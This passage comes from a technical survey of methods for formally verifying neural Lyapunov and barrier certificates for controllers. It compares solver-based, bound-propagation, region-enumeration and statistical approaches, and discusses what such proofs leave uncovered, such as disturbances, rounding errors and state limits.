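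1. The solver returns (0, 1). The next state is (2, 0.5), and v rises from 1 to 4.25. To make v fall at this state, β has to exceed 5.33. Suppose training stops at β = 6.
2. The solver returns (4, 3). The next state is (8, 1.5), and v rises from 70 to 77.5. This state requires β above 7.11. Suppose training stops at β = 8.
3. The solver returns "unsat". The change in v is now −¾(x₁ − 4x₂/3)² − ⅔x₂², which is negative everywhere except at the origin.

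Two well-chosen states were enough here, but with a neural network, each repair can cause new violations elsewhere, and the loop may never end. Li and colleagues add that CEGIS typically needs a specially designed starting network and that the final network may be hard to verify.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the general pattern behind such loops. A neural proof has two parts: a proof rule, which lists inequalities that imply the desired property, and a certificate, which is a function that satisfies them. Lyapunov's theorem is one such rule. Another, from computer science, is that a program must terminate if some quantity with a finite minimum falls at every step. A simulator that only returns the next state is enough to train the certificate, because training requires only samples of the system's behaviour. But the SMT query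 that proves the inequalities hold at every state requires the full model.

SMT solvers accept a wide range of formulas, which varies by solver. Z3 handles polynomials but does not support cosine, while dReal supports cosine but needs finite bounds on every variable. According to Li and colleagues, these solvers typically scale poorly because they make little use of parallel hardware.

### Mixed-integer encodings of ReLU networks

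For networks built from ReLU units, the search for a violation can become an optimisation problem. A ReLU unit with input z and output y has two modes: y = z when z is positive and y = 0 when it is negative. If z is known to lie between −1 and 3, a variable a that may only be 0 or 1 can select the mode:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ 3a, y ≤ z + 1 − a.

These constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. They are all linear except the requirement that a be 0 or 1, so a mixed-integer solver can find the largest value of v(f_π(x)) − (1 − κ)v(x) over the region, for some small κ > 0. If that maximum is zero, v falls by at least the fraction κ per step. The expression always equals zero at the origin, which satisfies the non-strict inequality, so in principle the proof doesn't need to exclude a neighborhood of the origin, although a real solver still works with a numerical tolerance.

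This approach requires the policy, the Lyapunov candidate and the dynamics to be piecewise linear. That rules out tanh units and the squared length φ(x)ᵀφ(x) that Richards and colleagues use, even if φ has leaky ReLU layers. The sum of the absolute values of φ's outputs would work with those layers. If the true dynamics are replaced with a piecewise-linear approximation, the proof covers only the approximation unless the constraints also include the approximation error.

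In the worst case the solver has to try every combination of modes, and 50 undecided units have about 10¹⁵ combinations. Good solvers rule out most of these early, but Li and colleagues still describe the approach as suited to relatively shallow networks.

### Linear bounds and branch-and-bound

The program α,β-CROWN, described in the tutorial by Li and colleagues, computes bounds instead of solving the network exactly. The bounds are always valid but may be loose, so the program tightens them where necessary.

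The program represents the expression, including the dynamics, policy and v, as a graph of simple operations. For each nonlinear operation, it finds linear lower and upper bounds that hold over the range of inputs that can occur. For a ReLU unit whose input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper bound is u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower bound is αz for any α between 0 and 1. For sines, the bounds are tangents and chords. The program then works backwards from the output to the state, substituting one bound into the next, until it has a linear function aᵀx + b that lies below the whole expression on a box. The signs of the entries of a determine which corner of the box minimizes this function, so computing the minimum takes almost no time.

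Linear bounds keep track of how quantities depend on each other, which interval arithmetic loses. For example, when z is between −1 and 3, z − ReLU(z) ranges from −1 to 0. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 3, because it subtracts the largest ReLU(z) from the smallest z, and the smallest ReLU(z) from the largest z. The linear bounds put ReLU(z) between αz and ¾(z + 1). The difference is then at least z − ¾(z + 1), which is never below −1, and with α = 1 it is at most z − z = 0, so the bounds are exact here. The choice of α matters, since α = 0 would give an upper bound of 3, and the program can optimise it. Linear bounds help with the decrease condition in the same way, because it also involves a difference between two closely related quantities, v now and v one step later.

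When the bound on a box is too loose to prove the inequality, the program splits the box in two and tries again on each half, a method called branch-and-bound. The program can split the longest side or the side along which the linear bound varies most. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at once.

Since the program accepts only boxes as input, the user has to restate a condition on a level set as a condition on a surrounding box. For a box B, a level c and a small κ > 0, the program checks that every x in B satisfies at least one of these two conditions:

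- v(x) ≥ c;
- v(f_π(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)v(x), and f_π(x) lies in B.

If the proof succeeds and v is positive away from the origin, the states in B with v(x) < c form a safe set. Every trajectory that starts in this set stays in it, with v shrinking at least geometrically.

The first condition exempts states outside the level set. In the worked example with the box |x| ≤ 1.2, v rises at x = 1.1, so a check that required v to decrease over the whole box would fail. Setting c = 0.81 exempts that state, so the check can succeed.

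The requirement that f_π(x) lie in B rules out steps that leave the box, which occur in the linear system from the CEGIS example. With v = x₁² + 8x₂² and the box |x₁| ≤ 5, |x₂| ≤ 3, the state (4, 3) is in the box and v falls from 88 to 82 in one step, but the next state (8, 1.5) lies outside. An engineer could avoid this by using only level sets that fit inside the box, which here means c ≤ 25. The condition on the next state allows c up to about 33. At that value the level set extends past the box at both ends, and only the part inside the box counts.

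The origin needs care here as well, because both sides of the decrease inequality are zero there and the slightest looseness in the bounds makes the check fail. In an introductory example with κ = 0.1, Li and colleagues therefore accept any violation below 10⁻⁶. The program then proves v(f_π(x)) < 0.9v(x) + 10⁻⁶. Applying this bound repeatedly shows that v falls to about 10⁻⁵, provided that the trajectory stays in the box, but it does not prove convergence to the origin. For continuous time, they leave a small level set around the origin out of the check and prove that every trajectory reaches it in finite time. In both cases, linearisation can prove the remaining convergence to the origin.

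The program first searches for a violation by gradient descent from many starting states. If it finds none, it computes the bounds once for the whole box and then starts splitting it. It returns one of three results. "Verified" means the inequality holds on the whole box, "falsified" comes with a state that violates it, and "unknown" means the time or memory ran out first. In the last case, the condition may hold by too small a margin for the bounds to confirm it, or the search may have missed a violation. An "unknown" result doesn't show that the controller is unsafe, but the set remains unproved, and a user who needs a guarantee has to lower c, retrain the network or allow more time.

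This family places fewer restrictions on the network than the other three. It allows ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softmax units, convolutions, products, quotients and trigonometric functions, in any combination. The bounds are also differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so training can raise the proved lower bound directly, whereas ordinary training improves only the values at sampled states. Li and colleagues call this certified training. For a simulated drone moving in two dimensions, it produced a model that took a fifth as long to verify as one trained with CEGIS.

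### Enumerating the pieces of a ReLU network

A ReLU network divides the state space into polytopes (regions with flat sides) and is affine (linear plus a constant) within each one. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all these regions and checks them one at a time. The method is for continuous time, so f(x) here is the rate at which the state changes, and the decrease condition requires the rate of change of v, ∇v(x)·f(x), to be negative.

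The algorithm starts in one region and crosses each of its faces. Crossing a face switches one or more units on or off, which gives the inequalities of a possible neighbour. A small linear program then tests whether that neighbour has any volume. In a deep network, each region of one layer contains its own regions of the next, so separate processors can subdivide different regions independently.

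Once the program has a region, the remaining checks are simple. An affine function on a polytope has its minimum at a corner, so v is positive on the region if it is positive at every corner other than the origin. The gradient of v is constant within the region, so f is the only nonlinear part of the decrease condition. The program bounds f with linear functions, as α,β-CROWN does, and splits the region where necessary.

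As a one-dimensional example, suppose x changes at the rate −x + x³ and v(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. On the interval from −0.9 to 0.9, v is linear on each of two regions that meet at the origin. At the outer corners, x = ±0.9, v is 0.9. On the right-hand region, the gradient of v is 1, so v changes at the rate x³ − x, which is negative for x between 0 and 0.9. By symmetry, v also decreases on the left-hand region.

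As in this example, the origin must always be a corner, because an affine function cannot have an isolated minimum in the interior of a region. Yarbrough and colleagues ensure this by removing the biases from the first layer. They still exclude a neighborhood of the origin, but its half-width is only 10⁻⁶. They report corresponding half-widths of about 10⁻⁴ for FOSSIL (a tool that uses dReal), 10⁻² for LyZNet, and 0.1 for a recent training method that uses α,β-CROWN.

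The number of regions can be very large. One network with eight inputs and two layers of 256 units had 6.4 million, which the program listed in under 16 minutes. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that even deciding whether a ReLU network is positive away from the origin is co-NP-complete, so no method can avoid such growth in every case unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false. A single bad state is quick to check, but all known methods for proving that none exists can take exponential time.

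The enumeration worked well for small networks. The table shows how long two of the programs took to verify valid ReLU Lyapunov functions. α,β-CROWN ran on a graphics processor and Hyperlyve on a 64-core processor. The epidemic model has one state variable per connected population.

| System | State variables | α,β-CROWN | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz system | 3 | 32.7 s | 11.7 s |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | over 1 hour | 143.2 s |
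| Epidemic model | 5 | 139.7 s | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic model | 6 | 21.8 s | 3.4 s |
| Epidemic model | 7 to 10 | over 1 hour | 3.2 to 3.3 s |

Yarbrough and colleagues trained these functions in their own CEGIS loop, with at most 24 units per layer, so the networks suited their verifier. The comparison doesn't show how α,β-CROWN would perform on smooth networks or on networks trained with its own bounds. Hyperlyve was also useful on candidates that failed. An early candidate for the Lorenz system had violations in many regions. Both programs found one in about two seconds, and Hyperlyve returned 221 within 12 seconds, all of which the learner could use in the next round.

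The method requires v to be a ReLU network, but the dynamics can be any continuously differentiable function, including one with a tanh controller. Yarbrough and colleagues call their verifier complete, meaning it confirms every valid candidate, but their proof assumes unlimited splitting. The safe set is only the part of the checked polytope covered by a level set that fits inside it, because trajectories can leave through a side even if v decreases throughout the polytope. Yarbrough and colleagues nevertheless present the whole polytope as certified.

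### Candidates from an untrusted source

None of these verifiers depends on where a candidate came from, so a person could guess one or a language model could propose it. In the method of Richards and colleagues, the proof stays correct even with a wrong label or a poor optimiser, though either can make the proved set small.

Cao and colleagues use a language model to propose a formula for a Lyapunov or barrier function and, where the problem calls for one, a policy. Their program turns the relevant theorem into a list of inequalities and tests them on sampled states, which filters out bad proposals with little computation. It then sends each remaining inequality to SMT solvers or to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small, fixed program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. The language model also writes the Lean proofs, but it cannot change the statement to be proved, and the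 program rejects any proof with a missing step or an added assumption. A candidate counts as verified only when every inequality has either an "unsat" answer from an SMT solver or a proof that the kernel accepts.

One of their examples has two state variables and a cosine in the dynamics. The model generated a policy and the barrier function 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is positive on the safe side in their sign convention. SMT solvers proved three of the four inequalities. The fourth required the barrier function to increase everywhere on the unit circle. Only one of the solvers could handle this query, because of the cosine and the unbounded state space, and it timed out after 30 seconds. The first two Lean proofs failed because of technical errors, and the third showed that the rate of increase is at least 0.3.

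Cao and colleagues verified certificates for 81 of 105 benchmark problems (77%), compared with 60% when the model had only one attempt and no feedback. SMT solvers alone left 22 of those 81 certificates unresolved. The certificates are formulas short enough for a proof assistant to handle, not trained networks, but the proofs establish the exact conditions, with no tolerance and no excluded region around the origin.

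## What does a proved certificate guarantee, and what does it leave open?

If a verifier proves the Lyapunov conditions on a bounded level set V(c), every trajectory of x′ = f_π(x) that starts in V(c) stays there and converges to the origin. The proof guarantees only this. For example, it doesn't limit how long convergence takes unless it includes a minimum rate of decrease for v. If v falls by at least 10% per step, it drops below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps.

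The guarantee carries over to a physical machine only if six premises hold:

- The dynamics f are those of the machine.
- The controller knows the true state.
- The policy π is still the one that the verifier analysed.
- No disturbance acts on the machine, or the proof covers every disturbance that can occur.
- Trajectories from the level set stay inside the region that the verifier checked.
- Rounding errors invalidate neither the proof nor the controller's commands.

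Richards and colleagues write that their method works "without ever identifying unsafe states as safe". This is true of the map f_π, given exact arithmetic and a valid Lipschitz constant. They also assume deterministic dynamics, a known state and a given policy. Their pendulum was simulated, so f_π described it exactly, but on real hardware any of these assumptions can fail.

### The wrong motor and the wrong policy

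The worked example had the plant x′ = 1.5x + 0.5x³ + u and the policy u = −x, with a proof for |x| ≤ 0.9. Suppose the real motor can deliver at most 0.5 in either direction. At x = 0.8 the policy outputs −0.8 but the motor delivers −0.5, and the state moves to 0.96 and then to 1.37. The region of attraction shrinks to |x| < 0.68, so the proof covers some states that diverge on the real system.

Using the wrong model to compute a Lyapunov candidate does less harm than using it in the proof. Richards and colleagues computed their sum-of-squares candidate for a pendulum without a torque limit, but checked it on the pendulum with the limit. The mismatch made the certified set small but not unsafe. When the dynamics are learned from data, the proof also has to bound the errors in the learned model.

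Changing the policy has the same effect as changing the motor. With u = −0.6x, the closed loop becomes

x′ = 0.9x + 0.5x³,

and the region of attraction shrinks from |x| < 1 to |x| < 0.447. The state 0.8, which the old certificate covers, now goes to 0.98, 1.34 and 2.42. The old certificate is void, although its function is still useful: x² decreases under the new policy wherever 0 < |x| < 0.447, so a new check would certify any level below 0.2. A change can also be harmless. With u = −1.2x the region of attraction grows to |x| < 1.18, and the old set stays safe. Only a new check can distinguish these cases. This matters for reinforcement learning, where the policy changes with every update. Richards and colleagues allow for policies computed in this way, but each update then produces a new f_π that needs its own proof.

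### Convergence with a wall in the way

Richards and colleagues define safety without state limits, so if there is a wall at 45°, a state can meet their definition and still lead to a collision.

Take a linear model of a pendulum that a controller brings upright, with the angle θ in radians, the angular velocity ω in radians per second, and time steps of 0.2 seconds:

θ′ = θ + 0.2ω, ω′ = 0.8ω − 0.2θ.

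The function v = θ² + θω + ω² falls by exactly 16% per step from every state, so all its level sets are invariant and every trajectory converges. A pendulum that starts at θ = 0.4 (23°) and swings outwards at ω = 1 would pass through angles of 0.60, 0.74, 0.84 and 0.88 before turning back. The wall is at 0.785, so the pendulum hits it before it can return to upright.

The certificate accounts for the wall only if the whole level set fits between −0.785 and 0.785. The largest angle in V(c) is √(4c/3), which limits c to about 0.46. The starting state above has v = 1.56, so it is now outside the certified set.

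The state θ = 0.78, ω = 0 is also outside the certified set, with v = 0.61, but it is safe. The pendulum swings inwards from there, and after two steps v is 0.43, which is inside the set. So a rejected state is only one that hasn't been proved safe. Any state that reaches the certified set without breaking a limit is itself safe, and an engineer who can prove this for a given state can add that state to the set.

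### Disturbances

Now let something push on the worked example at every step:

x′ = 0.5x + 0.5x³ + w.

A constant disturbance of w = 0.2 leaves no safe set. Even a state that starts exactly at the origin drifts away, moves slowly past 0.58 and diverges after a few dozen steps. If w can vary but |w| never exceeds 0.1, every state that starts with |x| < 0.87 ends up within 0.21 of the origin, though it may not settle at the origin itself.

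An error e in the measured state has the same effect here, because the policy then applies u = −(x + e) and the next state shifts by −e. A controller that estimates its state from camera images always has some error of this kind.

When random noise is unbounded, a certificate can only give a probability. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves one such result for continuous time. The theorem requires the expected rate of change of v to be negative throughout the level set V(c), except at the origin. A trajectory from x₀ then stays in the set and converges with probability at least 1 − v(x₀)/c. This lower bound is 90% where v(x₀) is a tenth of c, and zero at the edge of the set.

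### State limits and disturbances together

*Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) extends the Zubov approach to systems x′ = f(x, w), where at each step the disturbance w can take any value in a known bounded set W. The safe robust domain of attraction contains every state from which, under all possible disturbances, the trajectory stays within the state limits and converges to a target set. The target set must be invariant under every disturbance. In the example with |w| ≤ 0.1, the target could be the interval |x| ≤ 0.21.

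The method follows sets instead of single trajectories. Let X₀ contain only the starting state x, and let X₁, X₂ and so on contain every state that the system could occupy after one step, two steps and so on. Each set has the cost

Ψ(X) = (largest γ in X) · (largest α in X),

where α(x) grows with the distance from the target, and γ(x) is the earlier factor for state limits, infinite outside the permitted region. The total cost is

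U(x) = Ψ(X₀) + Ψ(X₁) + Ψ(X₂) + …

U is infinite if at least one disturbance sequence could break a limit or keep the state away from the target. Serry and colleagues prove that U is finite exactly on the safe robust domain of attraction.

U also decreases under any disturbance. The actual next state x′ is in X₁, so everything reachable from x′ is also reachable from X₁. The cost from x′ is therefore at most the cost from X₁, which gives U(x′) ≤ U(x) − Ψ(X₀).

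As before, the network learns a bounded version of U. Serry and colleagues estimate the training values from 1,000 or 3,000 random disturbance sequences per starting state. Random sequences can miss the worst case, so these values may be too optimistic, but this cannot make the certificate wrong, because the verifier treats w as a second input and covers all its values. For every state between an inner and an outer level of the network's function v, and every w, it checks that:

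- v falls by at least a fixed amount ε;
- the state respects its limits;
- the next state lies in the checked box.

Further checks verify that the inner level set lies inside a quadratic safe set, whose guarantee applies from there, and that no step from the inner set goes beyond the outer level.

Three of the four examples compare this training with training that ignores disturbances. The first is the two-machine power system with uncertain damping and two circular obstacles. The second is a system that converges so slowly near the origin that its linear approximation is not enough to prove stability. The third is a rod on a loose pivot, with limits on its angle (45°), speed, torque and torque rate. The table shows how long α,β-CROWN took to verify each network's set against the full range of disturbances.

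| System | Uncertain quantity | Trained without disturbances | Trained with disturbances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two machines | Damping, 0.25 to 0.75 | failed | 19.5 s |
| Slowly converging system | Coefficient, 1 to 2 | 22.9 s | 38.6 s |
| Rod | Pivot position, ±4% of the rod's length | failed | 43.0 s |

The networks trained with disturbances gave the largest certified sets in all three cases. Quadratic functions were also verified in every case but gave smaller sets. When Serry and colleagues removed the disturbances, the networks trained without them gave larger certified sets than those trained with them. Training with disturbances also needs more data. For the power system, computing the training values took 278 seconds instead of 1.9. In the fourth example, the method certified a larger set than an earlier technique that assumes the unknown quantity stays constant.

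All four disturbances vanish at the origin, so the target set in every example is the origin. A steady wind would not vanish there, so it would require a larger target set. The theory covers that case, but Serry and colleagues consider finding a first certified set around such a target an open problem for general systems.

The certificate also guarantees the state limits only at the time steps. The power system moves in steps of 0.2, and its obstacles have a radius of 0.25. Two successive states can both lie outside an obstacle while the straight line between them cuts across its edge. A guarantee for the continuous motion requires an argument about what happens between steps.

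### The edge of the checked region

In continuous time, a trajectory can leave the checked box only by crossing its boundary, so it is enough to prove that v exceeds c everywhere on that boundary. *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) includes this condition as a separate inequality. Liu and colleagues similarly require that the level set not touch the boundary.

In discrete time, the same boundary condition protects only the connected piece of the level set that contains the origin. A continuous map sends that piece to a connected set that also contains the origin and cannot extend past a boundary where v is too high. But a neural v can be low in several separate regions, and a step from one of the other pieces may land outside the box. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) avoids this by requiring the next state from every certified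 state to lie in the box, the same condition as in the α,β-CROWN tutorial.

### Rounding errors

Computers round nearly every result, and this can go wrong both in the verifier and in the controller.

Many verifiers don't give exact proofs. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that few or none of the submitted tools were sound once rounding was taken into account. The judges could also, in principle, have accepted both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample that was valid only within a numerical tolerance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a stricter rule that requires counterexamples to satisfy the input conditions exactly. This makes "falsified" answers more reliable but doesn't test "verified" ones.

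A verifier can avoid the problem by always rounding its bounds outwards, so that the true value lies between them. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) does this for a different stability certificate, also uses exact fractions, and treats any numerical overflow as a failed proof.

None of this helps if the controller itself computes something else. Suppose a programmer writes the policy of the worked example as

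u = (10⁸ − x) − 10⁸.

In exact arithmetic, the controller u = (10⁸ − x) − 10⁸ equals −x, and the certificate for |x| ≤ 0.9 is valid. In 32-bit floating point, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 10⁸ − x rounds to 10⁸ and u is always zero. Without control, every trajectory that starts away from the origin diverges.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used similar sums to build image classifiers whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the computer's operations. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results for these networks. The order matters because parallel hardware may not always add numbers in the same sequence.

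Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for pairs of similar images that a certifier had wrongly guaranteed to receive the same label. For normally trained networks, he found them only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter in practice. He then took a network for handwritten digits and added large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. Its accuracy hardly changed (98.33% instead of 98.40%), but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were demonstrably false at the standard distance of 0.3.

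Both studies concern classifiers, but the remedy also applies to control. Murray bounds how far rounding can move a network's output. For a controller, that bound limits the error in u, so a robust proof can treat the error as another disturbance. *Formally Proving Invariant Systemic Properties of Control Programs Using Ghost Code* (2025) similarly proves a property of a control program in exact arithmetic, then adds explicit bounds on the rounding error. Rounding in v matters less because the machine never has to compute v while it runs.

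### Statistical certification

When a proof would take too long, an engineer can settle for a statistical estimate. For continuous-time systems, *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) estimates the highest rate of change of v in a level set, excluding a small set around the origin that needs a separate proof. If the highest rate is negative, v decreases throughout the rest of the level set.

1. Start many searches at random states in the shell. Each search climbs towards higher rates of change, with random noise added at every step.
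2. Divide the final values into blocks and keep only the highest value in each block.
3. Fit an extreme value distribution, the standard model for such maxima. It has a location μ, a scale σ and a shape ξ. When ξ is negative, the distribution ends at μ − σ/ξ, which serves as the estimate of the highest rate.
4. Repeat the fit on resampled data to get an upper confidence bound for that endpoint.
5. Accept the level set if the bound is negative and the data fit the model reasonably well.

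For example, with μ = −0.5, σ = 0.1 and ξ = −0.5, the endpoint is −0.3, which suggests that v decreases everywhere in the shell. If ξ is −0.1 instead, the endpoint is +0.5, and the method rejects the set even if no search found a violation.

Zanotta and colleagues used a 99% confidence level for the reversed Van der Pol oscillator. This means that, if the assumptions hold, the bound should fall below the true maximum in at most about 1% of repeated runs, not that 99% of the states are safe. The confidence level applies to a single level set, whereas their search for the largest acceptable set tests a series of them.

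The result relies on assumptions instead of a proof. The searches must have run long enough for their final states to follow a particular long-run distribution, the highest rate must occur at isolated points, not on a plateau, and the blocks must be large. In general, finite data cannot confirm that the searches have covered the shell well enough, even if the fit is good. Zanotta and colleagues therefore call the result a "conditional statistical certificate".

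For the oscillator, a sum-of-squares proof covered 95% of the region of attraction. The statistical method accepted 83% with the same polynomial and 37% with the paper's own simpler candidate.

They also applied the method to a system with 500 state variables, at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, in under ten minutes. Sum-of-squares proofs reached 20 variables in that time. But by their theorem, ξ is −2/N for an ordinary smooth maximum with N state variables. For N = 500, ξ is −0.004, and the endpoint is 250σ above μ. If the fit gave −0.005, the endpoint would be 200σ above μ, so an error of 0.001 in ξ can decide the outcome. The system was also linear, and standard linear algebra can directly determine the stability of a linear system that size. The test therefore shows that the computation is feasible at this scale, but not that the method would catch a rare violation in a nonlinear system.

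## How do certificates scale when the state is measured exactly?

Formal proofs handle far fewer state variables than the 500 in Zanotta and colleagues' statistical test. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) needed nine and a half hours on a graphics processor to check the decrease condition for a robot arm with eight state variables. Their controller received the exact state, and they chose the networks to make the proof easier.

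### Fixed policies and trainable ones

Papers on certified neural controllers address two tasks. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) describes the first, in which a regulator must certify a vendor's finished controller without changing it. In the second, researchers train the policy and the Lyapunov function together, so they can change the policy until a proof succeeds.

The worked example shows how much this freedom can matter. For the plant x′ = 1.5x + 0.5x³ + u with the fixed policy u = −x, no method can certify a state beyond |x| < 1, because the trajectories out there do not converge. Joint training could move the policy to u = −2x. The closed loop is then

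x′ = −0.5x + 0.5x³,

and x² decreases wherever 0 < |x| < √3, or about 1.73. The certified interval is 73% longer, although the certificate is still x² and the verifier is no better. A larger certified set in a joint-training paper may therefore reflect a better controller, a better certificate or both.

### Joint training, from solvers to Zubov's equation

In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), Dai, Landry and colleagues trained a policy and a Lyapunov function together for discrete-time systems. They used ReLU-type networks so that a mixed-integer solver could check the result and supply counterexamples for further training. Wei and colleagues note that the method assumed exact dynamics without disturbances. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) used α,β-CROWN for the proof.

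*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) attributes the small certified sets in this earlier work to two practices. Most methods train inside a fixed box, which limits the region they can find. They also tend to need a carefully tuned initial controller, since counterexamples help only when the policy and the certificate already nearly work. Random sampling is no substitute in higher dimensions. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so nearly every random state would lie outside it.

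The first training stage therefore chooses its states deliberately:

1. Use gradient steps on the state to find one batch where the network's v is below a level c, and another where v is close to 1, its value outside the region of attraction.
2. Train v towards a solution of Zubov's equation, and train the policy to make v fall faster.
3. At intervals, simulate trajectories from inside the current set, and widen the box to include every state that the convergent ones visit.

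Zubov's function depends on the whole future trajectory, which would take a long simulation. Li and colleagues simulate only a short time T and let the network estimate the rest:

W(x) = tanh( a∫₀ᵀ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt + artanh W(x(T)) ).

The constants a and p are positive. Often, 50 one-millisecond steps are enough. The second stage is a counterexample-guided (CEGIS) loop that finds violations by gradient search.

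Both stages were necessary on the cart-pole and on a drone that moves in a vertical plane. When the first stage was removed or used random sampling, no run passed even a test on simulated trajectories. With the first stage alone, every run passed that test, but a gradient-based search then found violations in all of them.

The form of the policy matters too. Li and colleagues tested controllers released with *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control*, and none of them held the system at the intended equilibrium. For a mass whose acceleration equals u, one controller gave u = 0.3733 at the origin instead of zero. A mass at rest on the target would accelerate away, so no proof of convergence to that point could be valid. Their own policy avoids the problem with the formula

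u(x) = c · tanh( N(x) − N(0) + artanh(u*/c) ),

where N is a neural network, c is the actuator limit and u* is the command that the equilibrium requires. At the origin the two N terms cancel and u equals u*.

### Where the large factors come from

The paper's abstract reports regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than those of earlier methods. The factor of 5 is for a vehicle following a curved path, a system with two state variables. Three other two-variable systems gained less, between 2.3 and 3.8 times. The factor of 150,000 is for the planar drone, which has six state variables. That region is not proved, though an empirical test using gradient-based search found no violation in it.

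The largest gain with a formal proof is a factor of 330, for the cart-pole, which has four state variables. The best earlier method succeeded on the cart-pole in only one of five runs.

Volume ratios also exaggerate progress in higher dimensions. A set that is r times as wide in every direction has rⁿ times the volume, where n is the number of state variables. A volume ratio of 150,000 in six dimensions therefore corresponds to a set about 7.3 times as wide, and a ratio of 330 in four dimensions corresponds to a set about 4.3 times as wide.

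For the drone, much of the gain comes from extending the region beyond the old training box. The new region has a volume of 6.6 million, compared with about 2,700 for the box in the same units. Even if an earlier method had filled the whole box, its region would have been about 2,400 times smaller than the new one. The best earlier method filled less than 2% of the box.

According to the abstract, proofs are also 40 to 10,000 times faster than with dReal. All of these comparisons use systems with two state variables. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the time fell from almost 11 hours to 4 seconds. For path tracking with the higher steering limit, it fell from 114 seconds to 3.8 seconds, a factor of 30, which is slightly below the claimed range.

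Li and colleagues got this speed from α,β-CROWN after making two changes to it. First, they derived tight linear bounds for the slopes of tanh and sigmoid units, because the decrease condition in continuous time contains the gradient of v. Second, they let the program adjust the levels while it runs. It tries to prove that v decreases between a low level c₁ and a high level c₂, and if it finds a violation near c₂, it lowers c₂ and continues. The boxes it has already verified remain valid because the new condition covers fewer states. Earlier methods restarted the whole proof for each new level.

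The proof shows only that trajectories reach a small level set around the origin, as in the α,β-CROWN tutorial. In the fully verified examples, this set took up less than 0.1% of the region.

Even the faster verifier slowed sharply as variables were added. Verifying the cart-pole took 21 hours, about 20,000 times as long as verifying the two-variable systems. For the drone, Li and colleagues proved only that trajectories never leave one particular level set. They did this by checking a very thin band at its edge, which took 58 hours. For a drone in three dimensions, with twelve state variables, more than a million sampled trajectories converged, but longer searches often still found violations of the decrease condition.

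### Networks with a limited slope

Wei and colleagues chose a network that makes the proof easier. The structure of each layer fixes an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant before training. In principle, this limit excludes no smooth Lyapunov function v on a bounded region, because dividing v by a large enough constant brings its slope under the limit and preserves the decrease condition. The limit also yields bounds on the second and third derivatives, so a verifier can approximate v with a Taylor polynomial on each box and bound the error.

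The certificates had one to three hidden layers of 128 tanh units. The drone and the robot arm each used a certificate with one hidden layer and a policy with 32 ReLU units. Training began from a linear quadratic regulator because random starting weights often failed in higher dimensions.

For a pendulum, the certified set covered 72% of the state box with the smallest network, compared with 29% for an earlier neural method and 23% for the linear regulator. For a cart-pole it covered 5.4%, against 0.19% for the regulator. The new verifier completed the decrease check for the cart-pole in 13 seconds, while dReal had returned no result after four hours. α,β-CROWN produced numerical errors on most of the decrease checks, so there is little evidence of its speed on them. On the simpler check that v is positive, α,β-CROWN took 11 seconds for the robot arm and the new verifier took 9.

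All of these proofs allow for a permanent disturbance, so they guarantee that trajectories end up near the origin, not that they reach it. The disturbances are small; for the arm, the disturbance is a vertical force of at most 0.025 newtons. But the neighbourhood excluded from the arm's proof has radius 0.24, almost half the 0.5 that the box extends from the origin in its narrowest direction.

A verification time means little without the size of the certified set, as two of the results, both for similar cart-poles, show. Wei and colleagues certified a set with a volume of about 0.5 in 13 seconds, while Li and colleagues certified one of about 306 in 21 hours. The carts differ in mass, friction and motor limits, so these figures don't show which verifier is better.

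### Proofs for finished policies

Someone could freeze the policy in either of these methods and train only v. The final check would work the same way, because it always tests a finished pair of networks. But the reported sizes and success rates would no longer apply, because training could not repair the controller.

Song and colleagues designed their method for fixed policies. They look for a box that the closed loop maps into itself, which α,β-CROWN can check directly. Such a box rarely exists in a nonlinear system's original coordinates, so they first train an invertible neural network to change the coordinates.

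The linear system from the earlier counterexample search shows why this helps:

x₁′ = 0.5x₁ + 2x₂, x₂′ = 0.5x₂.

The square |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1 is not invariant, because the state (1, 1) moves to (2.5, 0.5). With new coordinates z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 5x₂, the system becomes

z₁′ = 0.5z₁ + 0.4z₂, z₂′ = 0.5z₂.

Any state in the square |z₁| ≤ 1, |z₂| ≤ 1 now moves to one with |z₁| ≤ 0.9 and |z₂| ≤ 0.5, so the square is invariant. So is the corresponding rectangle in the old coordinates, |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 0.2. A neural network can bend the coordinates as well as stretch them, so the corresponding set in the old coordinates can have a curved boundary. Training leaves the policy unchanged, follows sampled states for three to five steps, and penalises those that leave the box.

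The method found a provably invariant set for all 45 controllers in its evaluation, while the baseline found none. The baseline's failure is weak evidence because Song and colleagues had to adapt it from a method that normally retrains the policy. The proof covers invariance but not convergence.

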